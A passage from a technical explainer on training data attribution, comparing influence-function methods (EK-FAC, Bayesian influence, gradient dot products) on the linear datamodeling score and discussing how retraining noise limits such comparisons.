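| Local Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian method's best score after a wide search over settings was 0.110, half that of EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well in language models. They sampled only the attention weights in their language experiments, so the two methods may also have covered different parameters.

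EK-FAC's small lead over gradient dot products suggests that curvature added little here. But we can't compare these scores directly with ASTRA's, because Kreer and colleagues define the LDS differently. The usual version ranks the retrained models for each query, while theirs ranks the queries for each retrained model. Suppose three queries have losses of 1, 2 and 3 whatever the training subset. A method that always predicts this order would get a perfect score on their version, even though the choice of training data didn't affect the losses.

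### Replacing the inverse with the identity

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, simply replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which reduces influence to the dot product of the training and query gradients. They argue that the dot product reliably shows whether a training example is helpful or harmful, even if it gets the size of the effect wrong.

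They first checked this on a logistic regression with 150 training points, 10 of them mislabelled. The dot products matched the ordinary influence scores almost perfectly. They then trained a three-layer network on 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled. The influence scores mixed harmful points with normal ones, while the dot products separated them.

The second result is evidence against inverting H in a nonconvex network, but it does not show that the identity is better than damped G. The test also measures only how well a method finds mislabelled points, which is easier than predicting retraining.

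The dot product can also get the sign wrong. Suppose G has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, the query's gradient is (1, 1) along the two eigenvectors, and the training example's gradient is (3, −1). The dot product is 2, which marks the example as helpful. With λ = 0.1, the curvature-weighted product is

3/10.1 − 1/0.2 ≈ −4.7,

which marks it as harmful. The two gradients agree where the curvature is high and disagree where it is low, so ignoring the curvature reverses the conclusion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the dot product can fail, particularly when the model is undertrained and its gradients are unstable.

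Evidence from retraining is mixed. Gradient dot products came within 0.023 of EK-FAC on Pythia-14M but did worse than EK-FAC on CIFAR-10. TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several points in training, also did worse in most settings than ASTRA, which inverts G more accurately.

### How training randomness limits the comparison

An influence estimate can't predict random differences between training runs, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect may have a low LDS. In the diffusion-model experiment described earlier, retraining one model on each subset had an LDS of only 0.503.

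Suppose the average output has a variance of 1 across subsets, and random differences between training runs add a variance of 4. Averaging R runs per subset reduces the random variance to 4/R, so the highest possible correlation is 1/√(1 + 4/R). The table shows how this would affect two methods whose correlations with the true averages are 0.6 and 0.5. These are Pearson correlations, but rank correlations behave similarly.

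| Runs per subset | Highest possible correlation | Better method | Worse method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Hong and colleagues trained 50 models per subset, and the ASTRA experiments used at least 50, except for GPT-2, which had 10. Kreer and colleagues retrained only one model per subset, for 100 models in each of their five repetitions on CIFAR-10. Using fewer models per subset leaves more noise in the retraining results, which lowers every method's score and makes real differences between matrices harder to see.

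The number of subsets also affects how precisely we can measure the correlation. With 100 subsets and a true correlation of 0.5, the measured correlation for one query has a standard error of about 0.075. Averaging over many queries reduces this error less than it would if the queries' errors were independent, because all the queries use the same retrained models and so share some of their errors.

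The influence scores are also noisy because they usually come from a single trained model, and a different random seed gives different gradients and a different curvature matrix. Averaging scores over several models reduces this noise, which is why it helped in the ASTRA experiments. Single-model scores should therefore be compared only with other single-model scores.

Kreer and colleagues found that LDS values changed substantially between their five repetitions, but the scores for EK-FAC, the Bayesian method and gradient dot products tended to rise and fall together. This is another reason to compare methods only on the same retrained models. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions do not capture the real effect of individual examples.

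*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a 2025 paper by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, responds to this problem by changing the target. As Kreer and colleagues describe it, the goal is to predict how removing data changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. The average output, which the LDS uses, is only one property of that distribution. Removing an example could make a prediction vary more between training runs without changing its average. An LDS based on averages would miss this effect whichever curvature matrix we used.
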